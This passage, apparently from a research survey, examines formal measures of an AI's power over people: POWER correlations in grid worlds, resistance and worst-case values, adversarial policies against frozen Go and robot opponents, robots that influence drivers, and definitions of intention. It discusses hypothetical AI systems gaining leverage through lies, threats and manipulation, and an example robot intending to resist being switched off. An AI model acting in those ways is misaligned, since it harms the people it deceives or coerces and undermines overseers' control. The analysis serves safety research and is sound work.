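When the human's and the AI's rewards were independent, the human had the most POWER when the human was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and less when the AI was better placed. Across all joint states, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated.

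The agents compete even though they cannot touch each other. Rewards depend on the joint state, so each agent usually cares where the other one is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither agent's POWER would vary with the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. The correlation of −0.5 therefore reflects the assumption that an AI is as likely to care about where people are as about where it is itself.

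When the two agents always had the same reward function, their POWER was identical in every state. The human's POWER was then slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139). Only the AI had learned to take both agents into account, so it made better use of the central position.

Harris and Suo then tried intermediate cases by giving the agents identical rewards some of the time and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. Harris and Suo warn that this threshold depends strongly on how one mixes the two cases. They also say that correlation is too crude to measure alignment in real applications, since an AI's goals could match a person's across most states even though the state the AI most prefers is the worst one for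 that person.

The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. An AI that knows exactly what someone will do in every situation can plan around them wherever they start, but this would be harder if the person noticed and changed course. Harris and Suo saw the pattern in many of their experiments, but not all. Because it may result from holding the human's policy fixed, anyone using the method should be careful about concluding that an AI's power does not depend on people.

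### When the agents can get in each other's way

Later experiments used a maze with 31 cells, which gives 961 joint states. In some of these experiments, Harris and Suo prevented the agents from sharing a cell, which left 930 joint states. The agents' rewards were independent throughout. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
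|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents were short-sighted, being unable to share a cell made their interests less opposed, because each had less POWER when the other was next to it and both benefited from keeping apart. When they were far-sighted, the same rule made their interests more opposed, because it let the AI trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest when it was two steps away from being able to trap the human. This opportunity had no visible effect on the AI's POWER until the discount rate was somewhere above 0.9, when the effect appeared fairly abruptly.

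In his exchange about the used car, Harris mentioned this corridor as an example of giving up options to restrict someone else's. To block the human, the AI has to stand at the entrance, where it has fewer options. Its POWER was higher when it could block the corridor but had not yet done so.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the human's position clearly affected the AI's POWER here, in a way that matters for safety. But the size of the effect may depend on freezing the human's policy, which the human learned while the AI moved at random and was unlikely to trap them. Someone who had seen the AI block the corridor before might leave it sooner or avoid it altogether, which would make the AI's position less valuable.

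### Harris and Suo's reasons for freezing

Harris and Suo froze people's behavior in their measure for two main reasons. A definition based on Nash equilibrium would not give a unique answer, since a game can have several equilibria with different values. And a powerful AI would probably learn much faster than people do, so their behavior would seem fixed from its point of view. Freezing also made the calculations manageable.

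The first reason is sound, as the three equilibria in Chicken show. But freezing other people's policies only replaces the choice of an equilibrium with the choice of which policy to freeze, and in Chicken that choice can also put the AI's value anywhere from 1 to 3.

The second reason supports treating people's behaviour as fixed only over periods too short for them to adapt. Harris and Suo acknowledged this in reply to a reader, agreeing that their set-up is a useful model in the limit case but "not really so in the transient case", when AI systems do not yet learn so much faster than people. They also said it is of little use for a game like chess between well-matched players, or for situations where neither side knows what the other will do.

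Learning faster does not always give an agent an advantage, although Harris and Suo describe the AI in their set-up as strictly dominant over the human. In game theory, a player whose policy stays fixed while the other side adapts is in the leader's position. If a person in Chicken always goes straight, a fast-learning AI will swerve and get a payoff of 1, while the person gets 3. The human in the grid experiments does badly partly because they prepared for an AI that moved at random. A slow learner who had planned for a capable AI might do much better.

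### Policies that depend on one partner

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had already measured how much an agent can come to rely on a particular partner. They trained pairs of agents that learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its environment, in several runs that differed only in the random seed. They then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another, and compared these pairs' scores with those of agents that had trained together.

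In their main test, laser tag, agents scored points by hitting each other with light beams in a small maze where they could see only part of their surroundings. On one map, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 on average, and pairs from different training runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The table shows the published losses for all five environments and results for agents trained by a method meant to reduce the loss.

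| Environment | Each agent learns with one partner | Agents learn with a mixture of partners |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 1 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, map 2 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 2.2% | None |

The published averages for the second map actually imply losses of about 61% and 13%, but the improvement is large either way. Agents lost almost nothing in the last two environments, presumably because they did not need to coordinate. Relying on a familiar partner is therefore a problem mainly when the partner's behaviour affects the outcome, which is also when an AI's power depends on people.

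The improved method trains agents in levels. Agents at the lowest level act at random, and each higher level learns to respond to a mixture of policies from the levels below. Lanctot and colleagues used ten levels for the results in the table. On the third map, the loss was 15.6% with five levels, almost as good as with ten, and 24.6% with three.

These experiments used learning agents from 2017 in simple games, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems dealing with people. The experiments do show that even an accurate model of one person can mislead, because the AI's POWER may depend on habits that the next person does not share. A mixture of models reduces this risk by allowing for differences between people. However, every model in the mixture still has a frozen policy, so the measure ignores how people might respond to what the AI does.

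A modeller can include people's strategic responses without assuming that they always find the best one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of people's power that accounts for their bounded rationality and social norms, and covers a wide variety of goals they might have. Modellers can compute it exactly by working backwards from the final step, or approximate it with a form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Both methods start from a given model of the world, so the modeller still has to specify how people respond.

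## Resistance: telling refusal from noise

Weber's definition of power depends on resistance, which a model that treats other people as part of the environment does not represent. When a request fails, such a model does not distinguish between a person who wasn't listening and one who worked out what the AI wanted and decided to stop it.

Suppose two people live in the flat at different times. One is distracted and ignores half of all requests at random. The other, who resists, knows how much reward the AI attaches to each joint state, can see how it has set the lamp, and moves only if the move would leave the AI worse off. An observer tests both by drawing goals for the AI at random and having it make requests without regard to those goals. Each person complies half the time, the distracted one by chance and the resisting one because a random move is as likely to hurt the AI as to help it.

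The observer therefore sets q to 0.5 for both people and gets the average best next reward of 0.719 calculated earlier, which is correct for the distracted person but too high for the resisting one. Suppose the AI leaves the lamp off with the resisting person. If it stays silent, it gets a, the reward for the first room with the lamp off. If it asks, the person moves only when c, the reward for the second room with the lamp off, is lower than a, so the AI gets the smaller of the two. The same holds with the lamp on. Asking never does better than silence, so the AI's only useful choice is between the two lamp settings, and its average is 0.667, the same as with a person who never moves.

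The error can be larger for a patient AI, and its size depends on how far ahead the resisting person looks.

| Person | Random requests agreed to | Average best next reward | POWER of a patient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 50% | 0.719 | 0.80 |
| Resists, looking one step ahead | 50% | 0.667 | 0.72 |
| Resists, looking further ahead | 50% | 0.667 | 0.67 |
| Never moves | 0% | 0.667 | 0.67 |

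A patient AI can trick someone who looks only one step ahead. Suppose its best state is the second room with the lamp on, and its worst is the same room with the lamp off. It leaves the lamp off and asks the person to move to the second room. The person sees that moving would put the AI in its worst state, so they go. The AI then switches the lamp on. The trick fails only when moving would help the AI at both lamp settings, which is true of a quarter of goals. It doesn't work on someone who looks further ahead, because they agree to move only if the best the AI could do in the second room is worse than the best it could do in the first.

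Empowerment helps even less here. With the distracted person at q = 0.5, it is 1.32 bits. The person who looks one step ahead is perfectly predictable for any one goal. They refuse at both lamp settings for a quarter of goals, at one setting for half and at neither for the remaining quarter, so the AI can produce two, three or four joint states. Its empowerment averages 1.54 bits, more than with the distracted person, because the AI can reliably send this person to places where it does not want them.

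### Finding resistance in data

Making requests at random can show whether asking causes people to move, but the overall compliance rate hides resistance, because half of the requests would not help the AI and a resisting person has no reason to refuse those. To detect resistance, the observer also has to record the AI's goal and sort the requests by whether they would have served it. The distracted person agrees to half of the requests that would help the AI, and the resisting person agrees to none. In practice the contrast would be weaker, because people sometimes misread the AI's goal. Someone who reads it correctly four times in five would agree to 20% of the helpful requests and 80% of the others.

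Even with such data, an ordinary POWER calculation can't represent the result, because it uses the same policy for the person whatever the AI's goal. A modeller can avoid this by folding the person into the environment separately for each goal and then averaging the best values. This correctly gives 0.667 for the resisting person. But it requires a rule for how people respond to each goal, and the behaviour of someone who has never seen the AI pursue anything they minded provides no evidence for such a rule.

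### What the AI can get whatever people do

A modeller who doesn't know how people would resist can assume that they would do so as effectively as possible. The worst-case value is the best the AI can guarantee under that assumption:

worst-case value = max over π_AI of min over π_H of E[total discounted reward]

In the game of Chicken, the AI gets at least 1 if it swerves, but may get 0 if it goes straight. Randomising doesn't help, because if the other person goes straight, the AI gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Its worst-case value is therefore 1. Turner first considered a version of POWER that averages these worst-case values over goals, as he explained in the discussion of his post with Stavrianos.

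Assuming the worst case for how other people behave is a natural way to formalise Weber's idea, since it counts only what the AI can bring about even if others resist. It also treats an unreliable person differently from an unreliable trolley. If a trolley's motor works half the time, the failures are chance events, so the modeller averages over them and a patient AI has a POWER of 0.80. If a person agrees half the time, the modeller instead assumes they do whatever most limits the AI, which is to refuse whenever it wants them to move, and POWER is 0.667. The calculation has to start from the stochastic game because the modeller needs to know which events are somebody's choice.

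It also needs a list of what people can do. So far the person in the flat could only refuse. If they could also change rooms unasked, after seeing how the AI had set the lamp, they could always pick the room that was worse for the AI. The AI's average next reward would then be 0.467, which is below the 0.50 that an AI with no choices gets when nobody opposes it. If the person had to choose a room at the same moment the AI set the lamp, the average would be exactly 0.50.

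Computer scientists ask a similar question about software components that have to work alongside others. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a formal language for stating what a group of players can enforce. In each state of their model, every player picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. Writing ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a statement means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes it true however everybody else plays. For the flat, starting in the first room:

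- ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ "the lamp is eventually on" is true.
- ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ "the person is eventually in the second room" is false.
- ⟨⟨AI, person⟩⟩ "the person is eventually in the second room" is true.
- ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ "the person is always in the first room" is true.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a processor that needs access to a memory cell. An older logic could express only what they call "collaborative possibility", meaning that all the processors together could get it access. The new one can also express "adversarial possibility", meaning that the processor gets access no matter what the others do. Treating a fully compliant person as part of the flat removes this distinction. The AI is then the only player and the person's agreement is part of how the flat works, so the false statement in the list becomes true.

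The notation also covers resistance by groups. Suppose the AI needs a door opened and either of two flatmates could open it, so it stays shut only if both refuse. An assessor who considered one flatmate's refusal at a time, assuming the other always agrees, would conclude that refusing makes no difference.

This logic has two drawbacks for measuring power. The first is that it has no probabilities, so a modeller has to represent an unreliable motor as another player, and the AI then cannot guarantee anything that depends on the motor. Refusal and noise become indistinguishable again, this time because both count as opposition. A stochastic game avoids this problem by averaging over chance and taking the minimum only over people's choices. The second drawback is that no general procedure can check a statement when players see only part of the state, as Alur and colleagues show, although checking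 takes time proportional to the size of the game when everyone sees all of it. This limit matters here because people who deal with an AI usually can't see its goal.

### Power over people who do not resist

The main objection to worst-case value is that it assumes people always oppose the AI, know what it wants and never make a mistake. Real people often go along with an AI because they are willing, deceived or afraid. A swindler has no worst-case power over his victims' money, because each could have declined to pay. Jones could have left the book unread and failed the course, so Dahl's worst-case power over his reading is zero, even though the threat made him almost certain to read it. In the flat, the worst-case value leaves out everything a fully compliant person adds to the AI's average next reward.

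This gap is serious for someone assessing an AI's danger, because deception and intimidation are among the things they most want to detect. The worst-case value is more useful as a lower bound. A modeller can report that the AI gets 0.667 whatever the person does, and another 0.133 as long as the person keeps agreeing. The modeller then needs to explain why the person agrees.

Worst-case value also assumes that people would accept any loss to stop the AI. In Chicken, if the AI goes straight, the other player does it the most damage by also going straight. That lowers the AI's payoff from 3 to 0, but the other player gives up the 1 they would have got by swerving.

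### The cost of refusing

Five years after Dahl, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* that an adequate measure of power must include what it costs A to acquire or use this power and what it would cost B not to comply, as well as how much A can change B's behaviour. He called B's cost the strength of A's power, because it measures how strong an incentive B has to do as A wishes. For cases where each side can put pressure on the other, he developed a different measure of strength based on game theory.

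A folded model can include the burden that asking places on the AI. If the person expects a favour in return for each request, for example, the modeller might subtract 0.1 from the AI's reward whenever it asks. With a fully compliant person, the AI then asks only if the second room is better by more than 0.1, and its average next reward falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

B's cost has no place in the model. It depends on the person's own rewards, and the induced transition function contains only their policy. Take the rule for limited rationality from earlier, with α = 1, and apply it to two people:

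- One would rather be in the second room, and values going there at 1 more than staying.
- The other would rather stay, by the same amount. But the AI will turn off the heating if they refuse, which they would mind by 2, so on balance they also value going at 1 more than staying.

Both people agree with probability 0.73, so the models that fold them into the environment are identical, and the AI has the same POWER and empowerment with either person. If the AI lost control of the heating, the person who likes the second room would still agree 73% of the time, but the other would agree only 27%.

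Harsher threats make the problem worse. If the person's aversion to the penalty were 5 instead of 2, they would agree 98% of the time. In the folded model, a person this frightened is almost as dependable as the lamp switch. The AI would have to carry out its threat only about one time in fifty, so it would also lose little by threatening.

A modeller who knows how much people would give up to stop the AI can also tell whether its worst-case value or its commitment value is closer to the truth. In Chicken, the AI gets its commitment value of 3 only if the person won't give up 1 to stop it. A person who is prepared to lose that much can hold the AI to its worst-case value of 1. But the modeller can't learn what people would give up from a log of their past behaviour if nobody in it ever faced that choice.

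### Opponents that could not adapt

Several experiments show how much an agent can gain from an opponent that never changes, and what happens when the opponent learns to resist. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used folding to attack simulated robots that had trained against each other in simple sports. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy, which turned the game into an MDP with the blocker as its only agent. They then trained a new blocker for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained for.

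The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers prevented the runner from seeing the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of the time. This test cut off the runner's reaction to the blocker, and it shows that almost all of the blocker's power depended on that reaction.

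Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%. But when they froze the retrained runner and trained a new blocker against it, the new blocker won at least as often as the original had. It used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

The same thing happened with a much stronger player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. It won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones, but otherwise played so poorly that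 amateurs could beat it. Letting KataGo search longer helped only partly. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

Wang and colleagues relate such results to exploitability, which is how far the best response to a player's policy scores above the game's minimax value. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax value is the agent's worst-case value, so its figure against a frozen opponent is that value plus the opponent's exploitability. If the opponent learns, the agent is certain to keep only the worst-case value.

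*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. The researchers also put the program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to learn. For the third defence, they trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, but it had the same weakness. The table compares the results of the two retraining defences with those for the robot runner. Each percentage is the attacker's win rate.

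| Defender | Before the defence | Same attacker, after the defence | Attacker trained against the new defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runner, retrained once | 86% | About 10% | 86% or more |
| KataGo, trained on positions from the attack | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds | 97% | A few per cent | 81% to 90% |

The new attacks on KataGo used much less computing power than the defences. The attack that won 92% of games used 8% as much as the defence, and one attack on the nine-round defender used less than 5%. The defences made attacks harder in some conditions. When KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, the best new attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version and 42% against the nine-round defender.

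A modeller can either overestimate or underestimate the attacker's power here. Using the "before" column as the measure overestimates it, by treating a weakness the defender can fix as permanent. Letting the defender learn and then testing only the old attack gives a figure close to zero, which is too low because a new search would find another weakness. Similarly, if people had learned to refuse an AI's requests, the modeller would have to update the model of the person and then search again for the AI's best policy.

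These defenders were all neural networks, and each was frozen again before the next attack, so the results are a poor guide to how quickly people learn. Tseng and colleagues note that in Go, a human can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack, and that the variations that defeated the retrained programs make little difference to a human defender. Similarly, someone who has learned to refuse one form of a request may well recognise the next.

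### Drivers who stop giving way

In experiments with people, influence faded within about an hour of practice rather than over a program's retraining. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated car that plans using the method Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2016, which predicts the driver's best response to each of the car's own plans. The car earned reward for slowing the driver down without a collision, while the drivers earned points for making progress. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

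The online participants passed the car more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < .001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = .248), where people had rarely yielded to begin with. In all three settings, the ten drivers got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving is unlikely to explain the whole change. It could still explain some of it, because the study had no comparison group that met a car not designed to slow them.

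Sagheb and colleagues then trained two imitation models on the highway data, one on the drivers' first four encounters and one on their last four, when the drivers yielded less. Both are accurate frozen models of the same ten people. A power measure computed from the earlier model would include influence that the car had lost by the end of the session.

Their larger follow-up, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that an AI can keep influencing people after they adapt to it. It models the human's policy as a function of everything that has happened so far. The robot treats the person as having a hidden strategy, such as driving defensively, and hidden habits for revising that strategy, which the robot's behaviour can also change. It keeps estimates of both and uses them to plan. This is the repair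 of putting memory and learning into the state, except that the robot has to infer what the person remembers.

Twenty people drove 180 trials each, 60 with each of three cars. The first car used the 2016 method, the second added random noise to that method, and the third modelled how people adapt. At first, all three slowed drivers or made them yield. By the end, people had found ways round the first two, but the third still slowed them on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. Drivers made less progress with it than with either of the others (p < .001 in both settings). So an AI that plans for resistance can have more lasting power than we would estimate from a frozen model of an experienced driver.

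Sagheb and colleagues count a robot's behaviour as influence only if the person acts differently and the robot gets more reward as a result. By this definition, the AI in the flat has no influence over someone who moves only when moving doesn't benefit the AI. Dahl's measure would still give the AI 0.5, because the person's chance of moving is zero if the AI doesn't ask and a half if it does.

Participants rated the car that modelled adaptation as the hardest to predict. A drone experiment in the 2022 study had tested unpredictability as a deliberate strategy. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller always made the drone give way when a person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and giving way late, to keep people unsure whether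 the drone would try to avoid a collision. The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away, although the test counts hundreds of crossings by the same 11 people as separate observations. People also seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but this trend was not significant (p = .09).

Both drones backed off if someone insisted, so a person who had known this could have gone first every time. The unpredictable drone probably did better because people could not tell what would happen if they insisted. In Harsanyi's terms, it gained strength by raising the expected cost of refusal, even though the actual cost had not changed.

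## Intention: people's own goals and the means used to move them

The unpredictable drone got people to wait by leaving them unsure what it would do. A gate across the room, or a screen showing the drone's planned route, might have made them wait just as often. A transition function that recorded only who crossed first would then be the same in all three cases. It would leave out whether the AI intended to hold people up, what means it used, and whether waiting served people's own goals.

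### Five ways to empty a room

Suppose we replace the AI's request in the flat with one of five other actions, and the person leaves the room nine times in ten after each.

- The AI says that the boiler in the room is leaking, and it is.
- The AI says that the boiler is leaking, and it isn't.
- The AI says it will turn off the heating unless the person leaves.
- The AI drives the person out in their motorised wheelchair, which fails to start one time in ten.
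- The AI vacuums a dirty floor, and the noise usually drives the person out.

If the state records only the lamp and the person's room, all five cases give the same induced transition function. The AI's one-step empowerment is 1.76 bits in every case, and a patient AI has a POWER of 0.80.

Some methods from earlier sections can tell a few of these apart. Cutting off the person's reaction removes 0.76 bits in every case except the wheelchair. Harsanyi's cost of refusal picks out the threat, provided the modeller knows what the person wants. But a full account of the differences depends on what would happen if something about the flat, the person or the AI were different:

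| Means | What would happen if things were different |
|---|---|
| True warning | The AI would not give it if the boiler were sound |
| Lie | The AI would give the warning whether or not the boiler was leaking |
| Threat | The person would stay if the AI could not control the heating |
| Carrying | The person would leave even if they had every reason to stay |
| Side effect | The AI would use a silent vacuum cleaner just as readily |

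The induced transition function describes what happens when the AI takes different actions in the flat as it is, but not what would happen if the flat had a different boiler.

### Testing whether something acts for reasons

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

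In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap, and the mouse goes left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change.

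To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in a causal model a companion variable, called its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position includes how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. An arrow from the ice's mechanism to the policy means that the mouse chooses differently when the ice changes. The method can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

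We can apply the test to the person and the trolley, which get the same score from POWER and empowerment. Suppose the person goes to the second room when asked because it is warmer. We move the heater to the first room, tell them, and have the AI ask again. If they now stay, they were acting on what moving would get them. The simple trolley still goes to the second room. A trolley with a thermometer might stay too, if its program compares the two rooms, so we need another change to tell it from the person. If we reverse a wheelchair's controls, its user soon learns to push the other way, but the trolley keeps driving the wrong way after we reverse its motor.

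This is consistent with the earlier argument, which concerned a single transition function. The test compares behaviour before and after a change, and it requires knowing whether the person was aware of it. A modeller who recorded one induced transition function for each arrangement of the flat could distinguish the person from this trolley.

The test detects systems that adapt, which creates two problems for anyone who wants to identify people. First, other systems can pass it, including a trolley that could relearn its controls. Second, a person modelled as a frozen policy fails it, because the policy cannot adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat that would not adapt if someone made the heater cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so it counts as an agent only when the process that created it is included. They conclude the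 same about most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. A modeller therefore has to apply the test to a person before folding them into the environment, because folding them in removes the adaptation that the test detects.

The test can also show whether an AI is trying to influence someone. Recommender systems might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. But if the designers trained that model on past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and so the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. In the flat, we could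 give the person earplugs. If the AI carries on vacuuming, the noise may have been a side effect. If it stops and tries a threat, it was probably trying to get them out.

### What the AI was trying to do

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention more directly. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

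The next table applies the definition to the AI in the flat. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that whatever the AI does to get the person out always works, and that it gets 1 if it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise.

| AI's goal | What it does | Another action | The other action, if the person leaves anyway | Did it intend the person to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | Vacuums: 1 | Does nothing: 0 | 0 | No |
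| An empty room | Vacuums: 1 | Does nothing: 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A clean floor, but it can vacuum only an empty room | Asks, then vacuums: 1 | Vacuums without asking: 0 | 1 | Yes, as a means |

The first two rows have the same action and the same effect on the person. Only the AI's reward differs, and the transition function does not include it. The last row shows that the definition covers steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. By their definition, the robot intends to acquire the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

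Agents often have several reasons for what they do. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and no single one of these would be enough. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The full definition therefore works with sets of outcomes, Y, and requires that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it]

where U is the agent's utility, π is the policy it followed and π′ is one it could have followed instead. Y must also be as small as possible, which excludes the mailing list because the inequality holds without it. Ward and colleagues add a similar condition for chance, so that an agent does not intend something that would have happened whatever it did.

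All of this takes place in the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis, while driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. In the flat, an AI with a broken sensor may give a false warning about the boiler without intending to deceive anyone. To distinguish this from a lie, the modeller needs to know what the AI believed about the boiler and to include a variable for what the person believes.

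Intention alone does not distinguish fair means from unfair ones. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender can do equally well by matching the preference or by always showing addictive content, and it intends the user to watch either way. If we replace the user with someone who isn't tempted by addictive content, matching still works every time but addictive content never does. To make this comparison, the modeller has to know how the second user would behave, which is again information about a world other than the actual one.

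Observers who don't know the agent's utility can use another version of the definition, in which they fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues apply this version to published experiments on agents trained in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far right of the level kept running to the right even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did adapt. The two versions agree when the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from its default policy only for a strictly better result.

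Language models meet those conditions only roughly. Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was intended to get them medical attention. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise the text or give more weight to avoiding harm. These are single demonstrations, and they show how easily an intervention on one outcome can change something else.

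The definition also leaves out foreseen side effects, which the law sometimes treats as intended. An AI that knew its vacuuming would drive the person out of their home every night would not intend this under the definition, but the person would be just as badly off. Besides, intention belongs to a particular policy, whereas POWER depends on the best policy for every goal. A modeller could combine them by testing each of those policies for intention. In the original flat at q = 1, with an independent reward for each joint state, the person is in the other room in the best state for half of all goals. A patient AI would intend to move the person if it had one of those goals, and would otherwise leave them where they are.

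### What the person was trying to do

A folded model averages over the person's goals as well as their actions. Suppose the person uses a wheelchair with a button for each of two rooms, which works only when the AI switches it on. They start in the first room, and each hour they are equally likely to want to be in either room for the next hour. The table compares three wheelchairs.

| Wheelchair | Wants the first room | Wants the second room | Average chance of moving | AI's empowerment |
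|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons work | Stays | Moves | 0.5 | 1.32 bits |
| Buttons do nothing, chair moves at random | Moves half the time | Moves half the time | 0.5 | 1.32 bits |
| Buttons swapped | Moves | Stays | 0.5 | 1.32 bits |

The AI has the same power in each row, because its only choices are the lamp and whether to switch the chair on. But the person always gets what they want in the first row, half the time in the second and never in the third. Once the modeller replaces the two columns of behaviour with their average, no one can recover the difference from the model.

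Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of the person's own power that keeps the goals separate. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal g, the modeller asks how likely the person would be to attain it if they were pursuing it:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the state s is already in g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the world has ended in a state outside g.
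- Otherwise, C(s, g) is γ_h times the average of C(s′, g) over the next state s′, where γ_h is the person's discount rate.

The average uses a model of how the person behaves when they have goal g, together with the AI's actual policy. The person's power combines the results for all the goals they might have:

person's power = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The sum is an effective number of attainable goals, so someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements, including that reliable options should count for more. This requirement makes the exponent ζ greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while four goals that can each be attained half the time give 4 × 0.5² = 1 effective goal, or 0 bits.

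With the wheelchair switched on and ζ = 2, the person has 2 effective goals if the buttons work, 0.5 if the chair moves at random and none if the buttons are swapped. In bits, that is 1, −1 and minus infinity. With the chair switched off they can only stay where they are, which gives 1 goal and 0 bits. Switching on a working chair therefore increases the person's power by a bit, while switching on either of the others reduces it. (These figures count only where the person will be next. Heitzig and Potham also require that the current state always satisfies some goal, which keeps power from falling below zero.)

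The measure and empowerment can differ on whether a change helps a person. Suppose an AI offers someone k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person chooses by the earlier rule for limited rationality. They pick the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β is larger for someone who chooses more reliably. At β = 3, the person's power is greatest with 19 options, when they choose correctly 53% of the time and have 2.40 bits of power. With 100 options, they choose correctly only 17% of the time and their power falls to 1.51 bits, although their empowerment rises from 4.25 bits to 6.64. Heitzig and Potham also consider someone who issues a wrong command one time in ten. With γ_h = 0.99, C rises from 0.89 to 0.96 if the AI asks for one confirmation, and a second confirmation lowers it slightly.

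### From a person's goals to their empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure with empowerment. They fold the AI into the person's world, so the AI's policy becomes part of the channel from the person's actions to later states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a random variable G for the person's goal, which the AI cannot see, and write ξ for the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. They prove that

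B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

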